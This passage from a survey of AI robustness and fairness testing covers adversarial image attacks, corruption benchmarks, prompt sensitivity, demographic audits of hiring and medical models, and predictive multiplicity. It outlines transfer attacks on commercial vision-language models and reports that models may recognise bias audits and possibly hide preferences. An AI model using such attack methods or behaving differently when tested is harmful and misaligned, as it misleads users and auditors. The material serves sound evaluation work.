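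Larger models and more data improve accuracy under attack, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a range of CIFAR-10 classifiers on up to 100 million synthetic images and estimated from the results that, with further scaling, this accuracy would level off at around 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

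### Comparison with people

The predicted ceiling of 90% is close to what Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. Their best classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong under attack. Three members of the research team then labeled those altered images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the classifier got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, compared with 73.7% for the classifier.

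Many of the images that people misclassified no longer matched their labels. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class, for example because the attack had turned a blurry horse into a plausible picture of something else. As described in the first section, the model is not at fault when the reference judge switches too. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%.

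Some of the apparent brittleness on this benchmark comes from the test, but most of it does not. The human figures are rough because the judges were three of the researchers. The comparison also favours people, because the search optimised the images to fool the classifier, and nobody can run such a search against a human brain.

A classifier can resist small pixel changes and still place the boundaries between classes differently from people. To test this, Reznik and colleagues picked two classes, such as lion and golden retriever, and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one robust classifier confidently called a lion and another a golden retriever. They made 1,008 such pictures using four classifiers. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture.

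Each classifier agreed with participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures that involved it. The design guarantees an average of about 50%, because whichever label a participant chooses, one of the two classifiers agrees and the other does not. The range does show that no classifier did noticeably better than the others. The pictures were not ambiguous to people, since the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so the figures do not apply to everyday photographs.

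### Current models that take images and text

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their best models, so an outsider cannot calculate the gradients. Attackers therefore run the search on public models and send the result to the private model. In a typical experiment, they take a photograph, say of a bird, and alter it until several public image models represent it much as they represent an unrelated target image. Then they ask the private model to describe the altered photograph. The attack succeeds if the description fits the target image, and another language model usually judges whether it does.

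In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced M-Attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Two later papers compare it with newer attacks. The first three rows below come from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), and the last three from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both papers used 100 pairs of images and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255.

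| Model | Success of M-Attack | Success of the newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

OpenAI's newer models are harder to fool with the same method. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar drop in attack success among the company's smaller models. An attack that altered both an image and its caption succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano and mini, but 33% on GPT-5 nano and 47% on GPT-5 mini.

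Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that such drops can overstate a model's robustness. The model resisted M-Attack almost completely, and the best of the other earlier attacks succeeded only 20% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy then covered parts of each image and recorded how the model's description changed, to find where an alteration would have the most effect. With that guidance, success rose to 70%. It was still 64% when they took the guidance from a public model and never queried Claude while preparing the attack. Without the guidance, success fell to 19%. The model had seemed robust mostly because the earlier attacks were weak, as had happened with the early defences. The same may be true of the GPT-6 models, since Zhao and colleagues raised their success rates on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to 73% and 75% by adding two more public models to the search.

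These success rates depend on a generous limit and a lenient measure. The limit of 16/255 is four times the ImageNet limit in the earlier table, and people in a small study by Zhao and colleagues thought that about a third of the altered images looked altered. With a limit of 4/255, every attack the researchers tried was weak against the GPT-6 models. They also used a stricter measure, which required the description to contain all the keywords that people had assigned to the target image. The attacks met it for 20% of the images with GPT-6 Astra, 16% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Many of the attacks counted as successes had therefore moved the description towards the target without making it match fully.

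Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help. The output of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, sometimes mentioned odd visual artefacts in the altered images, but its final answer matched the target image in 98% of cases. Vulnerability also varies widely between models of similar size. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attack success rates above 45% on the small public model Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when the changes were larger, and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision for every size of change tried.

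### What a successful attack says about ordinary use

A successful search proves that a failure exists near a particular input, and the effort it took shows how easily an attacker could find one. The search doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. In the loan network, a search with enough random starts always finds a change that gets the applicant at (4.5, 0) rejected. But only 8.3% of the possible values of x2 lead to a rejection, and the share of real applicants affected would be even smaller if spending rarely differed that much from its usual level. A model with an attack success rate of 60% can still fail very rarely in ordinary use.

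Critics of this research add that few real attackers need an invisible change. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign, and a dishonest loan applicant can lie about income. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, accept part of this criticism. They consider an attacker who controls objects in front of the camera more realistic than one who edits pixels inside the system. Physical attacks are harder because light, distance and viewing angle alter what the camera records. But Guesmi and colleagues reviewed 94 of them, including altered clothing, glasses and stickers, and report that a printed adversarial image can still deceive a classifier under different lighting and at different angles.

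The criticism does limit which systems have reason to defend against invisible attacks. A service that screens uploaded images has reason to pay for protection against edited pixels, because its users control every pixel they upload, but a bank whose applicants only fill in a form has little reason to. But models also fail under input changes that nobody designed.

### Fog, blur and a shift of one pixel

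Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known test of ordinary image damage in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and applied 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, frost, motion blur and camera noise, at five strengths each. Every model faces the same 75 damaged versions of each photograph, and no search takes place. For each kind of damage, the score is

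(the model's error rates, added over the five strengths) ÷ (AlexNet's error rates, added over the same five).

Some kinds of damage are harder to handle than others, so scores are measured relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012. The final score is the average over all 15 kinds.

ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, scored 76.7%, meaning it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. On undamaged photographs it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Three years of progress in accuracy had therefore carried over only partly to images affected by bad weather or poor cameras.

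Later models do better, though unevenly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models that differed in design and training on the same kinds of damage. They failed on 26.2% of the images on average, but the best model failed on 9.6% and the worst on 56.9%. When geometric shapes were laid over the images, the average failure rate was 45.2%, and individual models ranged from 8.1% to 89.1%. An operator who chose among these models by their accuracy on clean photographs could easily miss these differences.

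Moving an image sideways can change a network's decision, even though most image networks apply the same calculation at every position. This happens when a layer keeps only every second value to reduce computation. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between dark and bright: 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9. A layer that keeps the first, third and fifth values passes on 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the same layer passes on 9, 9, 9. Real layers combine neighbouring pixels first, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), Zhang gave networks two differently shifted copies of the same photograph. ResNet-50 put both in the same class 89.2% of the time, so the shift alone changed about one decision in nine.

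Many newer models cut the image into a fixed grid of squares and process each square as a unit, so a small shift changes which pixels share a square. While building their attack, Zhao and colleagues found that when two crops of the same photograph overlapped by less than 80%, the gradients in the shared area pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a similarity below 0.1. This shows that the calculation is sensitive to position, but they did not measure how often the model's decision changes.

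Video gives a more natural test, since neighbouring frames differ only by what happened in a fraction of a second. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) started from single frames and collected up to ten frames on either side of each. People removed any neighbour that no longer looked similar to the original frame. A classifier got credit only if it was right on every remaining frame in the group. The typical classifier's accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than on the single frames for one set of videos, and 10 points lower for another.

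That scoring rule resembles a search because it counts the worst frame of up to 21. If a classifier were wrong on 1% of frames, independently of one another, it would get all 21 right only 81% of the time. Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a classifier with a small error rate per frame can still show a large drop on this test. A single bad frame matters more in a system that acts on one snapshot than in one that averages its answers over a second of video.

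The image tests also don't account for how often each kind of damage occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave light and heavy fog equal weight, though a camera in a warehouse won't be exposed to either. To turn such scores into an expected failure rate, an operator would need to know the conditions in which the model will be used.

### Decisions that depend on how a question is put

A language model acts as a classifier when someone describes a case in words and asks it to decide, for example, whether a comment breaks a rule or a candidate deserves an interview. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so experimenters choose changes that a reader would consider irrelevant. They alter the prompt's layout, paraphrase it, reorder the options or add a detail that has no bearing on the answer.

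In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a heading and its text. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model that is now outdated, differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst layouts.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In a problem about counting kiwis, the remark was that five were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points for a small model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, then one of the strongest models available. A model judging a job candidate has more room to treat an irrelevant remark as relevant, because that judgment, unlike these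 problems, has no provably correct answer.

Some of the reported sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of each prompt. Many earlier tests had accepted an answer only if it matched an expected string, or had compared the probabilities of fixed answers without letting the model write anything. When Hua and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer was right in substance, the results varied much less between prompts. This is good evidence that older figures exaggerate how often a model's judgement changes. It is less reassuring for automated decisions, where a program often looks for an exact word in the answer. If the program expects "accept" and the model writes "approved", the applicant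 may be turned down even though the model's judgement was stable.

Randomness can also look like sensitivity to wording. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, and a number called the temperature sets how much chance is involved. Suppose a model accepts a borderline application 70% of the time. Two runs with the same prompt will then disagree 42% of the time, so if a test rewords the prompt once and 42% of such verdicts change, it has detected no effect of wording. Recent tests account for this in different ways. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) examines whether the position of the options affects ratings on an ordered scale. In June 2026 it ran ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the chance, and at 0.7. *StabilityBench* (2026), which studies how earlier turns in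 a conversation affect the answers of GPT-5 and Gemini models, averages the results of five runs.

Most benchmarks report only average accuracy, which can stay the same even when many of a model's decisions change. For example, a model might get 80% of yes-or-no cases right under each of two wordings but make its mistakes on entirely different cases. Its decision would then change in 40% of cases. A useful test therefore has to compare the two decisions on each case, as the search for discriminatory pairs does.

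The kinds of change also have different effects once a model is in use. An employer normally uses one prompt for every candidate, so the layout and the order of the options stay the same. A different layout might have led the model to select different candidates, which makes the outcome partly arbitrary, but two equally good candidates face the same arbitrary choice. Paraphrases and irrelevant details come from the candidates, so they vary between applications. If one candidate writes "I led a team of five" and another writes "five people reported to me", and only one gets an interview, the model has treated similar people differently. The employer can test for this before using the model by rewriting a sample of real applications and running each version several times.

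## Paired tests that change only a protected trait

An employer can test a hiring model for brittleness by rewording an application and running the model again, or for bias by changing only the applicant's name or sex. Economists developed this test for bias to study human recruiters, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the two best-known field studies. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés sent to employers in Boston and Chicago got 50% more callbacks under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points from about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

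A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would become suspicious, so field researchers compare averages across many employers. Earlier requests don't affect a model's decision unless someone supplies them, so a tester can submit the same application twice, changing only the protected trait, and compare the two decisions directly.

### Searching tables of personal data

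Automated tests of this kind began with small models trained on tables in which each row describes one person. Researchers often use Census Income, a set of 32,561 training records published in 1996, to train networks that predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000. Other tables cover German credit applicants and a bank's marketing calls.

The simplest search tries records at random, but most of them don't yield a discriminatory pair. Suppose changing a person's sex moves the score by 0.02, and scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Only 1% of records are close enough to the threshold for the decision to change, so the search tries about a hundred records for each discriminatory pair it finds.

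Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, use gradients to move records towards the decision boundary, where such pairs are more common. They work through one Census Income record, which consists of thirteen numbers, most of them codes for categories:

4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100

The ninth number is the person's sex, with 1 for male. Changing it to 0 leaves the decision the same, so this man and his female twin are not a discriminatory pair. The program then calculates, for each twin, whether raising each attribute would increase or reduce the model's error. It moves an attribute one unit in the direction that increases the error, but only if that direction is the same for both twins. Both twins get the same changes, so they still differ only in sex, but they have usually moved closer to the boundary.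 In the example, five attributes change.

| Attribute | Original record | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Type of employer | 0 | 1 |
| Occupation | 1 | 2 |
| Family relationship | 2 | 1 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 41 |
| Country of origin | 100 (missing) | 39 |

The program trims values outside the permitted range, so the code for a missing country became 39, the highest valid code. It then changes the sex again. This time the decision changes too, so the search has found a pair. If the decision had stayed the same, the program would have taken another step from the new record.

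A second phase looks for more pairs nearby. It tends to change attributes that barely affect the two scores, so that the pair is likely to stay on opposite sides of the decision boundary. In the example, changing weekly hours from 41 back to 40 gives another discriminatory pair.

On tabular data, this method produced about 25 times as many discriminatory records as earlier tools in the same time. Later tools extend it. *MAFT* (2024), for example, estimates the gradients from the model's outputs, so a tester doesn't need access to the weights. Its test is a commonly used size, starting with 1,000 records and then checking 1,000 neighbours of each discriminatory record found, for a total of up to a million candidates.

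The number of pairs such searches find is a poor measure of a model's bias. A thousand pairs that differ by an hour of work per week may all come from the same defect, and a longer search would find more of them. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) instead measures how much one person's result can vary. If a table records two sexes, five races and nine age bands, each person has 90 versions. Its tool groups the versions by the model's output and searches for people whose versions fall into the most groups.

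To estimate how often real records are affected, Huang and colleagues drew 100 records at random from each dataset, changed the protected attribute at random, and counted how many decisions changed. They repeated this for 100 rounds. They also searched the same 25 networks for discriminatory pairs.

| Dataset | Trait changed | Networks | Sampled records with a changed decision | Networks in which the search found a pair |
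|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | race | 12 | 0.8% to 2.5% | 12 |
| Bank marketing | age | 8 | 0% to 1.4% | 8 |
| German credit | sex | 5 | 0% to 2.1% | 3 |

A rate of 2% would mean 2,000 changed decisions in 100,000 loan applications. Sampling found no changed decisions in four of the bank networks, although the search found a pair in each. Those networks do break the specification, but if none of 10,000 random draws changes a decision, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

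### Two linked copies of one network

Huang and colleagues' search of these 25 networks starts with one person's record and identifies which neurons it activates. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, then looks for a different value of the protected attribute that would switch one of the neurons on or off. If the decision doesn't change, the search tries other combinations of neurons and then moves on to the next record. It can examine only the records it is given, here 1,500 per network.

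Their main tool, PyFair, removes this restriction by linking two copies of the network. The copies receive the same ordinary attributes, but their protected attributes can differ, and the combined network outputs 1 when the two decisions differ. The solver can then set the ordinary attributes as well as the protected ones.

For the loan network from the first section, the linked version takes two ages, x1 and x1′, and one spending figure, x2. While all four neurons are active, the two scores are 1 − 0.2·x1 and 1 − 0.2·x1′. One score must be at least zero and the other negative, so the solver searches for an x1 no higher than 5 and an x1′ above 5. Setting x1 to 4, x1′ to 6 and x2 to 0 satisfies every condition and gives the discriminatory pair described earlier. If this combination of active neurons had no solution, PyFair would try other combinations, up to 16 in total. With 100 neurons in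 each copy, the limit is about 10^60.

PyFair found discriminatory pairs in 15 of 17 income and credit networks when it varied several protected attributes at once. The searches took from ten seconds to more than eleven hours. PyFair also found pairs in all three networks retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce bias, although retraining had cut the sampled rate of changed decisions from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%.

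The search can still miss failures. In one of the credit networks, an earlier tool, Fairify, found a pair that both the single-copy search and PyFair missed. Showing that no pair exists is harder. Huang and colleagues built five networks with every connection from the age attribute cut, so they could not discriminate by age, but PyFair confirmed this for only two of them within 30 minutes.

Any of these methods may also produce a pair describing people who could not exist. The family relationships in the Census Income data include "husband" and "wife", so changing only the sex can produce a female husband, and the model's decision may change because of that contradiction. Huang and colleagues tell the solver which values each attribute can take, but that doesn't exclude impossible combinations of valid values. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022) describes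 LIMI, a tool that tries to generate more natural records. For a lender, a pair made from a real applicant's record is stronger evidence than thousands of solver-generated pairs.

### Names on job applications

Language models read free text, so an auditor can change a name or a way of speaking, not just an entry in a table. Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, which gave 24,024 pairs of decisions per model.

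GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.01 points for the small Llama-3.1-8B, although two of those results are not significant after a strict correction for testing many models. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

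Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is their only model from before 2024, so the claim of a reversal between generations depends heavily on it.

These gaps between groups understate how many individual decisions change. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). Only the candidate with the White name got the interview in 953 of these, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs produces the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15.2% of pairs, five times its gap, and even the most consistent of the later models did so in 2.3%. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two White names. Those would be brittleness rather than racial bias, though the rejected candidate would still lose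 the interview.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate salaries rather than make interview decisions. They produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills identical. Five mostly older models estimated average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

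The male and female versions also differed in wording, though. They described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example, because people often describe job candidates that way. Keita and colleagues therefore separated the effect of wording from that of the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four models, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Much of the gap therefore came from how the résumés described the candidates.

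The audit with the most recent models found no clear bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated each case, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale, which may reflect a small preference but did not meet the corrected threshold. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race on the same measure.

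Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities to test whether their method would detect them. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so their result is good evidence against a large bias in these tasks but much weaker evidence against a slight one.

### Patients with the same symptoms

The largest medical audit varied social circumstances as well as race and sex. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* summarises the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for patients in some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, according to *AI health literacy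 as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives effect sizes for individual models. It used 500 cases with 23 patient backgrounds and a control version that mentioned none. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. Effects on urgency were far smaller. Only two of the nine models changed their urgency ratings significantly for any group, and the largest reported increase was 3.0%, for homeless patients. Llama-3.1-70B rated Black and Native American patients 2.7% more urgent.

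A more recent audit focused on pain because doctors in the United States undertreat it in minority patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases. They gave each patient one of four races and one of two sexes, sometimes stated and sometimes suggested only by a name. About 69 of the 1,386 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and no difference remained significant. When they applied a weaker correction within single models, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients.

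The evidence against large differences is stronger for pain ratings than for drug recommendations. Every difference in ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For strong opioids, however, the first part of the study, on four small models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often they were recommended. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

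These two medical audits conflict less than they appear to, because the large effects that Omar and colleagues found involved housing, sexuality, gender identity and income, and Young and Matthews varied none of these. Young and Matthews also describe another triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not.

### Judging speakers by dialect

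An older experiment shows why an indirect cue can matter more than a stated trait. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standardised American English. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations that kept their meaning, and another contained unrelated tweets in each dialect. The prompts never mentioned race.

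In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In prompts where the defendant had committed murder and the choice was between life and death, the models chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. These figures combine both sets of tweets, so differences in content may account for part of the gap. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and garbled text, and concluded that a general dislike of nonstandard English could not adequately explain the results.

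When the prompts mentioned African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them only with positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Training on human feedback had improved the answers about stated race but had not clearly improved the judgements based on dialect. Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date. The distinction still matters for auditors, because a model can pass a test that states race and fail one that uses an indirect cue such as dialect.

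### Why the audits disagree

Differences in training explain some of the conflicting results, but the same model can favour different groups in different tasks. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a study by Nghiem and colleagues (2024) in which models favoured some groups when choosing between candidates and penalised the same groups when setting salaries. An employer who uses one model for both decisions would need to test it on each.

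The amount of detail in the prompt can also affect the result. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions not to discriminate did not remove these gaps. A test that uses a bare prompt may therefore miss bias that appears once a company adds its own job description and policies.

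Auditors also use different cues for the same group. Young and Matthews cite Tonneau and colleagues' analysis of 14.8 million prompts, in which names, stated labels and other signals changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. Models also miss some cues. Keita and colleagues tested whether four models could tell which group a résumé was meant to represent. The models identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If an audit using such résumés finds no bias against Native Americans, the reason may be that the models often didn't recognize the group.

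A model may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four copies of one application under different names, which looked like an audit. When they later asked the models in an open question what such a request was for, 89% of the answers were a fairness or bias test. The models always ranked these candidates equally. They may have been hiding a preference, or the ties may reflect identical qualifications, since the models also ranked candidates equally when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When applications varied in quality and hid the racial comparison, only 2% of the open answers mentioned a fairness test. A disguised test is therefore better evidence of how a model would rank real applicants.

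Finally, some decisions change at random, as they also do in tests of wording. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which six clinical models changed their chosen action in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when researchers reran an identical prompt. In an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Chance alone might account for the lowest of the audit's rates.

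### What else changes with the trait

A name suggests education, income and citizenship as well as race, as Keita and colleagues point out, so changing only the name may change several things the reader infers. If a model prefers Emily to Lakisha, it may be responding to race, social class or both. Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from distorting the result, but it doesn't separate race from class if the groups' typical names differ in both. Neither race nor class is a qualification for the job, so the decision is unfair in either case. But the cause matters for repair, because a model that no longer responds to race could still penalise a name that suggests poverty.

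In medicine, the trait may be relevant to the decision. A young woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that would be pointless for a man. A doctor may reasonably admit a homeless patient but let a similar patient with housing recover at home. Young and Matthews wrote one case about a sickle cell crisis, which is much more common among Black Americans than White Americans, so changing the patient's race also changes how typical the case looks.

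Comparing a model's decisions with doctors' can help separate justified differences from bias. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences in the *Nature Medicine* study did not match what doctors would recommend, which strengthens the case that the models were responding to stereotypes. But doctors are an imperfect standard. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid, a gap that a model would reproduce if it matched those doctors exactly.

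## Studies that retrain or rerun a model and compare its decisions on the same person

Some of the medical models in the last section changed their answers when researchers repeated an identical prompt. Once trained, the small networks that screen loan applications give the same applicant the same answer every time. But training involves chance, so a second network trained on the same records may reach a different decision about the same person. To measure these differences, researchers keep the input the same and train or run the model many times.

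### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training data rarely determine exactly where the decision boundary should run. Many boundaries fit the past cases about equally well but differ in the gaps between those cases, so the resulting models give some people different decisions. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

A simple measure is the share of people whose decision changes when one equally accurate model replaces another. Suppose a lender tests two models on 100 past applicants, and each gets 90 right.

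| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 86 | 4 |
| Model A wrong | 4 | 6 |

The models disagree about eight applicants, so the measure is 8%. As with reworded prompts, accuracy alone doesn't determine this figure. Two models that are each 90% accurate could disagree about anywhere from zero to 20% of applicants.

Studies measure disagreement among more than two models in two ways. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) averages disagreement over all pairs of models, which gives the chance that swapping one model for another changes the decision about a person. Other studies count every person about whom at least two models disagree. If nine of ten models accept an applicant and one rejects her, these studies count her as affected, although two models picked at random disagree about her only 20% of the time. This count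 is larger than the pairwise average and tends to grow as researchers train more models.

### Changing the random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, including a network's starting weights. An early study, *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021), compared networks in groups of 24 that differed only in their seed. In the German credit data, which had only 800 training records, at least one network's decision differed from the others' for 57% of people. On six other datasets, the figure was between 4% and 10%.

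Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, ran a larger test on medical images. They trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on five kinds of image, and varied only the starting weights of the last layer. At least one copy gave a different answer from the others on 1.2% of blood cell images with one design, and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. Pairs of copies disagreed much less often, on about 0.4% of the blood cell images and 11% of the ultrasounds. A hospital that swapped one of these ultrasound models for another would still change roughly one result in ten.

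The copies may not have been equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues treated two models as equal if the margins of error around their accuracies overlapped. There were only 156 ultrasound test images, so two copies could differ in accuracy on them by more than ten percentage points and still count as equal. A stricter test, which compares two models image by image, distinguished many more of the copies. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Some of the disagreement is therefore between better and worse models. A hospital would struggle to pick the better ones, though, because copies that did well on the validation images, which are normally used to choose a model, often did worse on the test images.

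More accurate models were also more stable. A larger network raised accuracy on the ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about 13 percentage points. Where a larger network was no more accurate, stability barely changed.

### Removing one person's record

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, asked how much one person's decision depends on whether somebody else's record was in the training data. For a person x, a training set S and a training method h, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

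max over i and k of | Pr[h(S) gives x decision k] − Pr[h(S without record i) gives x decision k] |

Leave-one-out unfairness is the largest change in the probability of any decision about a person that removing a single training record can cause. Black and Fredrikson fixed the random seed, so each probability was 0 or 1 and each person was either affected or not. For each dataset, they trained one network on all the training records and up to 100 more, each with one record removed.

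About 7% of people in the German credit data and 10% in the Census Income data got a different prediction from at least one of these networks. One network was trained without the record of a 39-year-old man who had left school after 11th grade and worked in the service industry. The network trained with his record predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed, college-educated woman of 51 earned more than $50,000, but the one trained without it predicted the opposite. Removing his record changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

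The share affected was about 77% for a network that matched pairs of faces. This probably overstates the effect of a single record, because the program also randomly chose which pairs to train on.

On most of the datasets, many of the affected predictions had a confidence above 90%, so a lender can't find the arbitrary decisions by looking only for low confidence. Adversarial training, the main defence against brittleness, increased the number of people affected by up to five times. A repair that makes decisions stable under small changes to the input can therefore make them less stable under small changes to the training data.

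### Resampling the training data

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how arbitrary each person's decision was. They built new training sets by drawing records at random from the original, putting each one back before the next draw. A typical set contains some records several times and leaves out about 37% of them, which is a far bigger change than removing one. They trained a model on each set and calculated each person's self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree:

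self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B·(B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, of which B0 output no and B1 output yes. If seven of ten models accept an applicant and three reject her, her self-consistency is 1 − 42/90, or about 0.53. With many models, an even split gives about 0.5.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, on several datasets, including COMPAS, which records criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. About half of the people in COMPAS had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models made a different prediction from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly.

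### Chance or prejudice

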